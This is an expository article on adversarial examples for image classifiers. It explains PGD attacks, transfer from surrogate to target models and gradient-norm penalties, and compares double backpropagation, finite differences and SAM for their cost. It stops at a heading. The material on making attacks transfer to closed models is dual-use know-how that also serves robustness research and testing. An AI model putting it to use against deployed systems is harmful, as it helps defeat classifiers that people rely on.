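# Penalising parameter sensitivity when generating adversarial examples: min-max formulations and the cost of second-order gradient penalties

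## What are an adversarial example, a surrogate model and parameter sensitivity?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier might label an altered photograph of a bus as an ostrich, even though people still see a bus. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that examples built against one network often worked on others, including networks trained on entirely different data. This is called transfer, and it matters for security because an attacker with no access to a model can build examples against a different one.

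Penalising parameter sensitivity is a way to improve transfer. The attacker favours examples that would still fool the network if its parameters changed slightly. Applying similar mathematics during training makes networks harder to fool.

### The loss and its two gradients

A neural network computes its answer from an input x and its parameters θ, the many numbers set during training, also called weights. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the answer is when the correct label is y. It is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

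The loss L depends on both the parameters θ and the input x, so it has a gradient with respect to each. (A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, and it points in the direction of steepest increase.) The parameter gradient ∇_θ L measures how the loss responds to small changes in the parameters, and the input gradient ∇_x L measures how it responds to small changes in the input. Training keeps the data fixed and changes θ by stepping against the parameter gradient, while attacks mostly keep θ fixed and change x by stepping along the input gradient.

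A classifier with two inputs and two parameters is small enough to work through by hand. It computes a score s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y·s)), the logistic-regression loss that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used for the same purpose. Take θ = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1. The score is 1.5, so the answer is right, and the loss is 0.201. Differentiating gives

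∇_x L = −0.182 · θ = (−0.365, 0.182), with length 0.408

∇_θ L = −0.182 · x = (−0.182, −0.091), with length 0.204

where 0.182 is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The two gradients share that factor. They differ in what it multiplies: the parameters in one case, the input in the other.

### Building an adversarial example

The attacker looks for an input x′ that makes the loss large while staying within a distance ε of x. For images, "distance" usually means the largest change to any single pixel value. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

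x′ₜ₊₁ = Π [ x′ₜ + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x′ₜ, y)) ]

Each step computes the input gradient at the current x′, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves that coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of the sign. The projection Π then limits each coordinate to within ε of its value in x. The "descent" in the name refers to the negated loss, so the steps increase the loss itself. PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed distance of x, while the older I-FGSM runs the same loop starting from x itself.

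In the small classifier the input gradient is always a negative multiple of (2, −1), so its signs are always (−, +). With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.2, PGD started at x = (1, 0.5) reaches (0.4, 1.1) in three steps, and the projection undoes any fourth. The score there is −0.3, so the classifier is now wrong, and the loss has risen from 0.201 to 0.854. A single step of size ε would reach the same point. As Goodfellow and colleagues note, for logistic regression that one step finds the allowed input with the highest loss.

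A deep network's loss surface is curved, so several small steps do better than one large one, though they aren't guaranteed to find the worst x′. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The end points lay far apart but had very similar loss values, which is decent evidence that other gradient methods would not find an x′ with much higher loss.

An ε of 0.6 is large relative to an input of (1, 0.5), and it has to be because this example has only two inputs. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the sign step shifts a linear score by ε·m·n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift in the score.

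### Adversarial training, min-max and bi-level

The obvious defence is to train on such examples, making fresh ones at every step as the network changes. This is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a single problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ within ε of x of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner problem, in brackets, is to find the worst input for the current parameters. The outer problem is to adjust θ to lower the loss at that input. In practice, PGD solves the inner problem approximately, and the outer step then treats x′ as ordinary training data. By Danskin's theorem, this outer step is valid when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, so the justification there is the experimental finding that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

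It also makes networks more resistant to attack, but lowers their accuracy on normal images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, their best network correctly classified 87.3% of normal test images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step PGD attack. The second figure is its robust accuracy, or accuracy on adversarial examples.

Adversarial training is usually written as a min-max problem, in which one level minimises a quantity that the other maximises. Min-max problems are a special case of bi-level optimisation, which *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023) defines as any problem whose upper level depends on the solution of a lower one. In a min-max problem the lower objective is exactly the upper one negated, but in other bi-level problems the two objectives may be unrelated. One of the paper's examples is picking a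 small, informative subset of a dataset. The lower level trains a model on the subset by minimising training loss, and the upper level evaluates the subset by the trained model's loss on held-out data. *Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* (Abolfazli, Sharifi and colleagues, 2025) writes adversarial training with a separate objective for the attack, and recovers the usual min-max form when that objective is the negated training loss.

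In a general bi-level problem, the outer gradient has to include a term for how the inner solution shifts as the outer variable changes, which takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues point out that this term drops out in a min-max problem with an unconstrained inner level, because the slope at the inner optimum is zero. Papers on adversarial examples often use the terms loosely, and some say "bi-level" where the narrower "min-max" would fit.

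### From a surrogate to a target

PGD needs the input gradient, which can't be computed without the network's parameters. An attacker who lacks them builds the example on a surrogate, a model whose parameters are available, and sends the example to the target, the model under attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) sets out a strict version of this attack, in which the attacker may not query the target at all while building the example. The transfer rate is the share of examples built on the surrogate that fool the target.

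Adversarial examples can transfer to other models, but they fool those models less often than they fool the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran I-FGSM for ten steps on 1,000 images, with ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a vision transformer with a quite different design, only 7.5% of the time.

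Differences in design explain only part of that loss. In *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 with examples built on a separately trained ResNet-50 and succeeded only 47.8% of the time. For four other architectures, the rate ranged from 32.3% down to 12.8%. Attacks on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were also weaker when built on a separate copy. Its accuracy was 50.0% against a seven-step PGD attack built on the network itself and 64.2% against one built on an independently trained copy.

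General fragility to disturbance cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer, either. In Szegedy and colleagues' original experiments on handwritten digits, examples built on one small network caused a 20.3% error rate in another with smaller layers, while random noise of greater average size caused no errors.

### The target as a surrogate with changed parameters

Two networks with the same architecture and training data can still differ in their parameters θ, because training starts from random weights and uses random batches of data. Gubri and colleagues therefore treat the target's parameters as random variables from the attacker's point of view. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a working security product where retraining with another random seed gives different parameters, but adversarial examples built on the retrained model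 still transfer to the original.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, turn this into a formula. If the surrogate has parameters θ, a target of the same architecture has θ + η for some change η, and the attacker wants

max over x′ of the average over η of L(θ + η, x′, y)

An example whose loss stays high across many values of η should then fool many targets.

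Any two parameter vectors with the same number of entries differ by some η, so introducing η is only a change of notation. The substantive assumption is that η lies in a norm ball, the set of all changes with norm ‖η‖ at most ρ, for some small radius ρ. Separately trained networks need not lie this close together. For example, reordering a network's hidden units can give a parameter vector far from the original that computes exactly the same function. The small ball is a model of how targets differ, and its usefulness has to be shown by experiment.

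The evidence for it is suggestive. When Gubri and colleagues replaced the single surrogate with one that varied its parameters during the attack, transfer rose from 47.8% to 78.7% on the other ResNet-50 and from 12.8% to 31.1% on the hardest of the other architectures, where the formula does not strictly apply. But their parameter samples came from several separate training optima, so this result supports varying the parameters more than it supports staying in a small ball. *LGV* (2022) provides more direct evidence, reporting that random changes to the surrogate's weights at each attack step raised transfer, while random changes in feature space did not.

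*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), a large evaluation, found that adversarial examples tended to transfer better between models that shared the exact backbone network, architecture family or pretraining, or had compatible training data. A target whose pretraining and training data differ from the surrogate's may therefore be far from "the surrogate plus a small change", even if the two have the same architecture.

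The small classifier shows how a change in parameters can affect an adversarial example. The adversarial input x′ = (0.4, 1.1) has a score of −0.3 on the surrogate. Two targets, with parameters (2.5, −1.5) and (1.5, −0.5), both classify the normal input correctly and lie at distance 0.707 from the surrogate. The first gives x′ a score of −0.65, so the example transfers. The second gives it +0.05, so the example fails. A parameter change η shifts the score by at most ‖η‖ times the length of x′, which is 1.17, so the example is certain to survive any change shorter than 0.3/1.17, or about 0.26. For larger changes, whether it survives also depends on the direction of the change.

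### Sensitivity, flatness and the two aims

Parameter sensitivity is how fast the loss changes as the parameters change. The usual measure is the norm, or length, of the parameter gradient, ‖∇_θ L‖. In the small classifier, it is 0.204 at the normal input and 0.672 at x′, so the attack has made the loss more than three times as sensitive to the parameters. To a first approximation, a parameter change of length ρ can raise or lower the loss at x′ by up to 0.672·ρ. The attacker's concern is a decrease, which would weaken the attack.

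A loss is flat around a minimum if small changes barely raise it, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Around a maximum, which an attacker seeks, the same terms describe how much small changes lower the loss. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) distinguishes the input loss landscape, traced by changing x, from the weight loss landscape, traced by changing θ. A network may be flat in one and sharp in the other. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) uses flatness in the parameters to give a plausible explanation of transfer. An example at a flat maximum depends less on the exact position of one model's decision boundaries, while a sharp maximum is more likely to reflect quirks of the surrogate. Low sensitivity is not quite the same as flatness, because the gradient is zero at the tip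 of a narrow peak even though the loss falls steeply around it.

An attacker, or a tester checking how well a closed model would withstand attack, needs adversarial examples that also work on other models. A defender needs robustness that carries over to new data, and adversarial training alone is poor at providing this. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a CIFAR-10 network that reached 84% robust accuracy on its training images but only 43% on test images. That gap is 41 points, compared with fewer than 10 for ordinary training.

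The attacker wants the loss at x′ to stay high when the parameters change, and the defender wants the loss on adversarial examples to stay low. Either could try to achieve this with a gradient-norm penalty, λ‖∇_θ L‖, where λ sets the penalty's weight. The defender adds the penalty to the loss being minimised, while the attacker subtracts it from the loss being maximised. But optimising the penalty by gradient steps requires differentiating the gradient ∇_θ L.

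## Why does penalising a gradient norm need second derivatives, and what does that cost?

Let g be the parameter gradient ∇_θ L. Differentiating the penalty λ‖g‖ requires the rate at which each entry of g changes with each parameter. These rates are the second derivatives of the loss, and they form the Hessian matrix, H.

### The derivative of a gradient norm

The norm is the square root of a sum of squares, ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …). To differentiate it with respect to one parameter θᵢ, apply the chain rule twice. The square root gives 1/(2‖g‖), and each square gives 2gⱼ times ∂gⱼ/∂θᵢ, which is the Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ. The twos cancel:

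∂‖g‖/∂θᵢ = (Hᵢ₁g₁ + Hᵢ₂g₂ + …) / ‖g‖

The bracket is row i of H times g, so for all the parameters together

∇_θ (λ‖g‖) = λHg / ‖g‖

*Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) reaches the same expression for training on normal data. If u = g/‖g‖ is the unit vector in the direction of g, the product Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in that direction.

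Some papers penalise the squared norm instead, as (γ/2)‖g‖², whose gradient is γHg. Near a minimum, g shrinks towards zero, so this gradient does too, whereas the Hu term from the unsquared norm need not. The unsquared norm has no derivative at g = 0.

For the two-parameter classifier with θ = (2, −1) and x = (1, 0.5), H has 0.149 and 0.037 on its diagonal and 0.075 off the diagonal. Multiplying by u gives Hu = (−0.167, −0.083). This points the same way as g, so one step lowers both the loss and the sensitivity. They align because the model has one layer and there is only one training example. In a deep network, Hg generally points in a different direction from g, so the penalty changes the direction of the training step.

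An attacker who keeps the surrogate fixed and changes x′ needs the derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to the input. The chain rule applies in the same two places, but mixed second derivatives (how the loss's slope in each parameter changes with each input value) replace H. The methods below work in both cases.

### One product instead of the whole matrix

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ entries. Storing them at 4 bytes each would take about 2.6 petabytes. The matrix is symmetric, so only about half the entries need to be stored, but they would still take about 1.3 petabytes.

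Zhao and colleagues conclude from this sort of arithmetic that optimising the gradient norm directly is infeasible on current hardware, because it would require the full Hessian. They are right about the matrix and wrong about the penalty. In their own formula H appears only multiplied by a vector, and the product has 25.6 million entries, the same as g. For any fixed vector v,

Hv = ∇_θ (g · v)

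Because g · v is a single number, one further backward pass differentiates it with respect to every parameter. The result is a Hessian-vector product, computed without forming H. Zhao and colleagues cite Barak Pearlmutter's 1994 work on such products, but only for how to choose a step size.

In *Deferred Poisoning*, He, Tian and colleagues (2024) timed the computation of the full matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, and of a single product of that matrix with a vector. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values, the full matrix took about 8 seconds and one product about 0.008 seconds. A ratio of that order makes sense because building the matrix takes one product per column. The paper overstates the number of backward steps, giving it as the square of the input size. For the parameters of a ResNet-50, the full matrix would take 25.6 million products.

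Chen and colleagues make a milder claim when they derive Adversarial Weight Tuning, their attack that retunes the surrogate. They reject a direct penalty on the parameter gradient because second derivatives bring "significant computational overhead", but they don't measure it. The overhead does exist, and amounts to a small multiple of the arithmetic needed for an ordinary gradient.

### Double backpropagation

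Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun worked out the exact method, which they called double backpropagation, in the early 1990s. They used it to penalise the input gradient, with the aim of improving accuracy on new data. Their formulas covered only networks with one hidden layer, as Etmann (2019) notes in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, which derives rules for a much wider class of networks. By 2019, researchers were using the method for purposes including stabilising image generators and defending against adversarial examples.

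Hand-derived formulas for these second derivatives are usually unnecessary. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, records each operation in a calculation and applies the chain rule to the record. It can do the same when the calculation includes a backward pass, which gives the second derivatives. Hand-derived rules can still reduce computation. For a penalty on the derivatives of all a network's outputs, Etmann's version saves up to a third of the calculations when the activation functions are piecewise linear.

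In *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022) count the computation required by a parameter-gradient penalty in a fully connected network. Layer k multiplies the previous layer's activations Aₖ₋₁ by a weight matrix Wₖ and applies a function φ to each entry, so Aₖ = φ(WₖAₖ₋₁).

1. The forward pass computes the activations Aₖ and the loss, with one matrix multiplication per layer.
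2. The backward pass carries an error signal Bₖ from the last layer to the first, with one more per layer.
3. Multiplying each Bₖ by the stored Aₖ₋₁ gives the gradient for that layer's weights, which takes a third. Plain training stops here.
4. Double backpropagation treats steps 1 to 3 as one long forward calculation whose output is the gradient norm, and backpropagates through all of it. Each recorded multiplication has two factors, and the chain rule needs a multiplication for each, so three per layer become six.

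The total is nine multiplications per layer, or 9L for a network of L layers, compared with 3L for plain training. With the penalty, a training step therefore takes the compute of about three gradient passes instead of one, where a gradient pass is one forward and one backward run through the network. Drucker and LeCun's input-gradient penalty needs only the first two steps in the record, so its second sweep is shorter.

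Double backpropagation also needs more memory, which a count of multiplications doesn't measure. In ordinary training, the software keeps the activations until the backward pass has used them, but it can discard each error signal as soon as it has used it. Double backpropagation has to keep the activations, the error signals and the weight gradients until the second sweep reaches them. The error signals are as large as the activations, so storing both takes roughly twice the memory of storing the activations alone. *OMP* (2025) derives the same doubling for a related calculation, which carries a directional derivative forward beside each layer's activations and then trains on the result. The paper notes that when memory is already full, the user must halve the batch size or the sequence length.

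### The finite difference

Since Hu is the rate at which the gradient changes in the direction u, two ordinary gradients a short distance r apart can estimate it:

Hu ≈ [∇_θ L(θ + ru) − ∇_θ L(θ)] / r

The error shrinks in proportion to r. In the small classifier, a step of r = 0.1 moves the parameters from (2, −1) to about (1.911, −1.045), and the estimate of Hu is (−0.173, −0.086), which is about 4% too large. With r = 0.01, the error falls below 0.5%.

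In practice, r can't be made arbitrarily small, because subtracting two nearly equal gradients leaves mostly rounding error. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, so if the two gradients agree to five digits, their difference has only about two useful ones. The lower-precision formats common in training large models carry fewer digits, so r has to be larger.

Zhao and colleagues put the estimate into the training step. With g₁ for the gradient at θ and g₂ for the gradient at θ + ru, the step follows

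(1 − λ/r) · g₁ + (λ/r) · g₂

so the penalty needs only a weighted average of two ordinary gradients (when λ = r the first term vanishes, leaving sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM). On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, this lowered the error of a WideResNet-28-10, a wide residual network, from 19.0% to 16.0%. An attacker changing x′ can use the same device, by taking the input gradient at both parameter settings and dividing the difference by r.

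The second gradient costs as much as the first, which brings the total to 6L:

| Method | Matrix multiplications per layer | Gradient passes | Held in memory together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 3 | 1 | activations |
| Finite difference | 6 | 2 | activations and one saved gradient |
| Double backpropagation | 9 | 3 | activations, error signals and weight gradients |

On these counts, the finite difference should be one and a half times as fast as double backpropagation. Karakida and colleagues timed both on an NVIDIA A100 while training plain multi-layer networks and ResNets of 18 to 152 layers on CIFAR-10. Time per epoch rose almost linearly with depth for both methods, and more steeply for double backpropagation. On the ResNets, the finite difference was more than twice as fast. The extra gap probably comes from moving the additional stored data and from second-derivative code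 that is less carefully tuned than the ordinary backward pass. Karakida and colleagues warn that running time depends heavily on hardware and software.

Even two passes take a lot of compute over a long training run. *Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (2025) proposes applying the penalty to only a few chosen layers and giving the rest their ordinary gradient. The amount of compute this saves should depend on where the chosen layers are, because changing an early layer alters every activation after it.

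### Better accuracy from the cheaper method

The approximation is faster than the exact penalty, and in Karakida and colleagues' experiments it also gave slightly better accuracy. It did best with a fairly large step, ε of about 0.1. Karakida and colleagues penalise the squared norm and displace the parameters by ε times the raw gradient, so this setting moves the parameters a distance of 0.1 · ‖g‖ and is not directly comparable with an r of 0.1.

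For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best test accuracy was 87.0% with the finite difference and 86.3% with double backpropagation. A WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100 without data augmentation reached 71.9% with the finite difference and 70.3% with double backpropagation. The gain was smaller for the same network on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, at 96.1% against 95.9%. A ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 reached 59.9% and 59.5%, each with a standard deviation of about half a point, so that comparison doesn't show a difference.

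These are the best results from a grid of settings, chosen by test accuracy, and the finite difference had some advantage because it had an extra setting to tune. That probably doesn't explain the whole result. Karakida and colleagues also tried a backward difference, which steps the parameters down the slope instead of up, and it reached only 86.2% on the ResNet-18 despite having just as many settings to choose from. With the penalty's weight held fixed, large forward steps still beat double backpropagation by more than one standard deviation.

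They argue that the large step helps because it changes what the penalty measures. Their finite difference equals the average of Hg along the line from θ to the displaced parameters, with g fixed at its starting value. It therefore includes curvature some distance from θ, whereas the exact penalty uses only the curvature at θ. For a linear model with squared error, H is the same everywhere and the two methods agree exactly, so any difference must come from the model's nonlinearity.

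To compare forward and backward steps, they analysed a diagonal linear network, a toy model in which each coefficient is the difference of two squared parameters. Many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly, and the training method determines which one is reached. They prove that, for small enough steps and penalties, a forward step biases training towards sparse solutions, which have few coefficients far from zero. A backward step weakens that bias. On synthetic data with a sparse true answer, larger forward steps gave lower test error until they became so large that training diverged. The ResNets showed a similar pattern, with the best accuracy at a fairly large step, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

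The same pair of gradients also appears in flooding, a training method that reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a chosen level, to prevent overfitting. Karakida and colleagues show that a step up followed by a step down, as the loss crosses that level, equals exactly one step on the finite-difference penalty. When they trained a ResNet-18 with flooding, the gradient norm began to fall once the loss reached the chosen level.

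### The same shortcut for input gradients

Defenders had used a finite difference for the input-gradient penalty a few years earlier. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, take the difference between two losses instead of two gradients. With d for the unit vector along the input gradient and h for a small step,

‖∇_x L‖² ≈ [ (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h ]²

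A first backward pass finds d, which the program then treats as a constant. A second, ordinary backward pass differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the parameters. Using h = 0.01, Finlay and Oberman found the method about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10. This is some evidence that the advantage grows with network size.

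On CIFAR-10, normal training took 2.06 hours, training with the penalty took 5.1 to 5.2 hours, and adversarial training with seven attack steps took 10.8 to 12.1 hours. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, a ResNet-50 took 20.3 hours to train without the penalty and 32.6 or 33.9 hours with it, depending on the penalty's weight. These increases of 61% and 67%, calculated from the paper's table, are larger than the 50% given in its introduction.

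The saving in time came with weaker protection against larger attacks. When the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the better of the two penalised networks misclassified 58.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 46.0% for a network adversarially trained at that strength. At 2/255, the same penalised network misclassified 18.5%, compared with 16.8% for a network adversarially trained at 2/255.

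### Operations without a usable second derivative

Double backpropagation also needs software that can differentiate every operation in the network twice. The software can leave out part of the second derivative without warning. For example, ReLU, a very common activation function, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin, so its second derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else. In practice the software uses zero at the origin too, which omits the effect of the jump.

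Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, trace what this does to an exact gradient penalty. They split the Hessian into two parts:

H = JᵀH_zJ + ∇_zL · ∇²_θz

where z is the network's output and J is its derivative with respect to the parameters. The first part treats the network as if it were linear in its parameters, and all the curvature in it comes from the loss function. The second part contains the curvature of the network itself, and most of its terms include the second derivative of the activation function. With ReLU those terms vanish, including everything on the diagonal.

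Without a penalty, a network using ReLU and one using GELU, a smooth function of similar shape, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the weight of the exact penalty rose to 0.1, accuracy improved with GELU and fell with ReLU. Gradually reshaping GELU towards ReLU also reduced accuracy when the penalty was on, but made no difference when it was off.

In the most direct test, Dauphin and colleagues changed only the activation functions' second derivatives. They gave ReLU an artificial one, a narrow bell curve around zero, and removed GELU's. This left each network's outputs and ordinary gradients unchanged but determined how well the penalty worked. So the missing terms matter, at least for penalties of this size.

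This also affects how to interpret Karakida and colleagues' accuracy results, because their ResNet-18 comparison used ReLU. When a finite step moves some units across zero, where ReLU's slope jumps, the finite difference includes the resulting change in the gradient, but the software's second derivative omits it. Some of the finite difference's advantage may therefore come from the curvature missing in the method it was compared with. Repeating the comparison with GELU would help settle this.

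When a model uses attention, the program may stop with an error because the second derivative isn't available. Attention is the operation in transformers that relates every element of a sequence to every other, and fast implementations avoid storing the full table of pairs. In the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user trying to compute a Hessian-vector product for a GPT model got the message that the derivative of the fast attention's backward step "is not implemented". This was still a general limitation in September 2026. Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) report in *FlashBoB* that none of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's standard attention function supports a second backward pass. Users have to fall back on a basic version that stores the full table.

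The fallback is slow and uses a lot of memory on long sequences. On an A100 with 80 GB of memory, the basic version ran out of memory on a single attention layer at 8,192 tokens. *GradMem* (2026), which trains a model through gradient steps taken inside the model, had similar problems at only 1,024 tokens, where a backward pass took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 GB. A purpose-built implementation of the second derivative reduced that to about 600 milliseconds and 30 GB.

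Givans and colleagues wrote code that computes the exact second derivative without storing the full table. At 4,096 tokens it was ten times as fast as the basic version and used 28 times less memory. They then trained GPT-2 Small, a language model, with an optimiser that computes a Hessian-vector product every ten steps. Training took 1.52 hours instead of 3.30. Much of that saving came from the nine steps in ten that needed no second derivative, which the basic version had also slowed down.

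Givans and colleagues isolated the effect of the second derivative by running both versions with fast attention everywhere else. Their code was then 1.22 times as fast as the other version with a second-derivative product every ten steps, and 1.70 times as fast with one every two steps. A gradient-norm penalty normally needs one at every step, so the speedup would probably be larger.

The limitation matters much less for attacks on images. A vision transformer that cuts a 224-by-224 image into 16-pixel squares handles about 200 tokens. At 256 tokens, the shortest length Givans and colleagues tested, the basic version took 1.8 milliseconds per layer and their version took 0.9. The finite difference avoids the problem at any length because it uses only first derivatives and runs on the fast attention code unmodified.

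## How can a worst-case change of the parameters stand in for the penalty?

For small ρ, changing a network's parameters by a vector of length at most ρ can raise the loss by at most about ρ‖g‖, which is the gradient-norm penalty with λ = ρ. Lowering the loss at the worst parameters within that distance therefore has nearly the same effect as adding the penalty, and it needs only ordinary gradients.

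### The worst change in a small ball

Near θ, a Taylor expansion gives

L(θ + η) = L(θ) + g · η + ½ηᵀHη + …

When η is short, the linear term g · η matters most. It equals ‖g‖ · ‖η‖ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A cosine never exceeds 1 and η is never longer than ρ, so g · η can't exceed ρ‖g‖. It equals ρ‖g‖ when η has length ρ and points along the gradient. With u = g/‖g‖ as before,

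η̂ = ρg/‖g‖ = ρu

max over ‖η‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + η) ≈ L(θ) + ρ‖g‖

If the curvature of the loss stays below M in magnitude throughout the ball, the linear approximation differs from the loss by at most ½Mρ² at every point, so their maximums over the ball also differ by at most ½Mρ².

The next term is (ρ²/2) · gᵀHg/‖g‖², where gᵀHg/‖g‖² is the curvature along the gradient. The true worst change points slightly away from the gradient, towards directions of higher curvature, but this adds only a term of order ρ³.

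For L = ½(4θ₁² + θ₂²) at θ = (1, 1), the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (4, 1), with length 4.123. With ρ = 0.1, the first-order estimate of the worst loss is 2.5 + 0.412 = 2.912. The change η̂ is (0.097, 0.024), and the loss at the perturbed point is 2.931. The difference of 0.019 is exactly the curvature term, because a quadratic has no higher-order terms. The worst point in the whole ball has a loss only about 0.00006 higher than the loss at the perturbed point.

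Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, made this argument for changes to the input and showed that training on the worst nearby input approximately penalises the input gradient. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, applied the same argument to the parameters, which gave SAM. For an attacker the sign is reversed, so the most harmful change is about −ρu and the lowest loss in the ball is about L − ρ‖g‖.

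### Other ways to measure the change

The Euclidean length is only one way to limit η. For any norm, the dual norm of g is the largest value of g · η over all η of norm at most 1. So the penalty that matches a ball of radius ρ is always ρ times the dual norm of the gradient. If the limit on η is a p-norm, the dual is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, and each entry of the worst η is proportional to sign(gᵢ)|gᵢ|^(q−1). With g = (4, 1) and ρ = 0.1, three common choices give:

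| What ρ limits | Worst change η | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length (p = 2) | (0.097, 0.024) | 0.1 × 4.123 = 0.412 |
| Largest single entry (p = ∞) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute entries (p = 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |

The second row, applied to an input, is the sign step that attacks use. Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2 for input changes, partly because the p = 1 limit penalises only the largest entry of the gradient. Foret and colleagues also found that p = 2 was typically best for parameter changes.

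Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, tested the spectral norm for weight matrices. This norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Its dual, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are its stretching factors in different directions. Under the spectral norm, the worst change to a layer is the layer's gradient matrix with every nonzero singular value set to the same size.

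Whether the spectral ball helped depended on the optimiser that took the outer step. With Muon, which evens out singular values in a similar way, a small vision transformer reached 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet using the spectral ball and 80.0% using the Euclidean one. With the more common AdamW, the spectral ball did worse, at 78.7% against 79.2%. A ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. Without an inner step, the transformer reached only 75.0% with Muon and 74.3% with AdamW, so for that network taking the inner step mattered much more than the shape of the ball.

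### Two gradients instead of a second derivative

The outer problem is to lower L(θ + η̂). Expanding the gradient at the perturbed point gives

∇L(θ + η̂) = g + Hη̂ + … = g + ρHg/‖g‖ + …

The first two terms are exactly the gradient of L + ρ‖g‖. A SAM step computes them without any second derivatives:

1. Compute the gradient g at θ on a batch of training data.
2. Move the parameters to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
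3. Compute the gradient again at that point, on the same batch.
4. Return to θ and step against the second gradient.

That takes two gradient passes, compared with about three for double backpropagation. In the quadratic example, the second gradient is (4.388, 1.024). The formula gives the same result by adding a tenth of Hu = (3.881, 0.243) to (4, 1). Nearly all of the added amount is in θ₁, the more sharply curved direction, so the step reduces θ₁ faster than plain gradient descent would.

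This is the same pair of gradients that the finite difference uses to estimate Hu.

### Why the dependence of η on θ may be dropped

The four steps treat η̂ as fixed, although it depends on θ through g. Applying the full chain rule would add a term for how η̂ changes with θ, and computing that term would again require the second derivatives.

For an exact maximiser, the extra term is zero. If the worst point lies on the boundary of the ball, the gradient there points outwards along η, since otherwise moving along the boundary would raise the loss further. As θ changes, η keeps its length ρ, so the change in η is perpendicular to η and its product with the gradient is zero. If the worst point lies inside the ball, the gradient there is zero. This is Danskin's theorem applied to parameters, and it assumes that the maximiser is unique.

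The one-step answer η̂ isn't an exact maximiser, so a small term remains. Dauphin and colleagues write it out in an appendix:

(ρ/‖g‖) · H(I − uuᵀ) · ∇L(θ + η̂)

The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of a vector along u. The gradient at the perturbed point is g + ρHu to first order, and g lies along u, so only ρHu contributes. The extra term is therefore of order ρ². In the quadratic example it is (0.0017, −0.0017), compared with a penalty contribution of (0.388, 0.024).

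Software can compute the term with Hessian-vector products. Foret and colleagues kept it in an initial experiment and were surprised that performance got worse. This may be because the term is divided by ‖g‖, which makes it large when the gradient is small. For the spectral norm, the term may not exist, because Zhong and colleagues point out that the worst change may not be unique or differentiable.

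The omission is harmless because η̂ has a fixed length. Some versions of SAM skip the normalisation and move the parameters by ρg. The loss at the shifted parameters is approximately L + ρ‖g‖², whose gradient is g + 2ρHg. The two-pass method gives g + ρHg, so dropping the extra term halves the penalty. Doubling ρ corrects for this. Dauphin and colleagues describe the unnormalised version as similar in performance to the original and easier to analyse.

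### SAM in training

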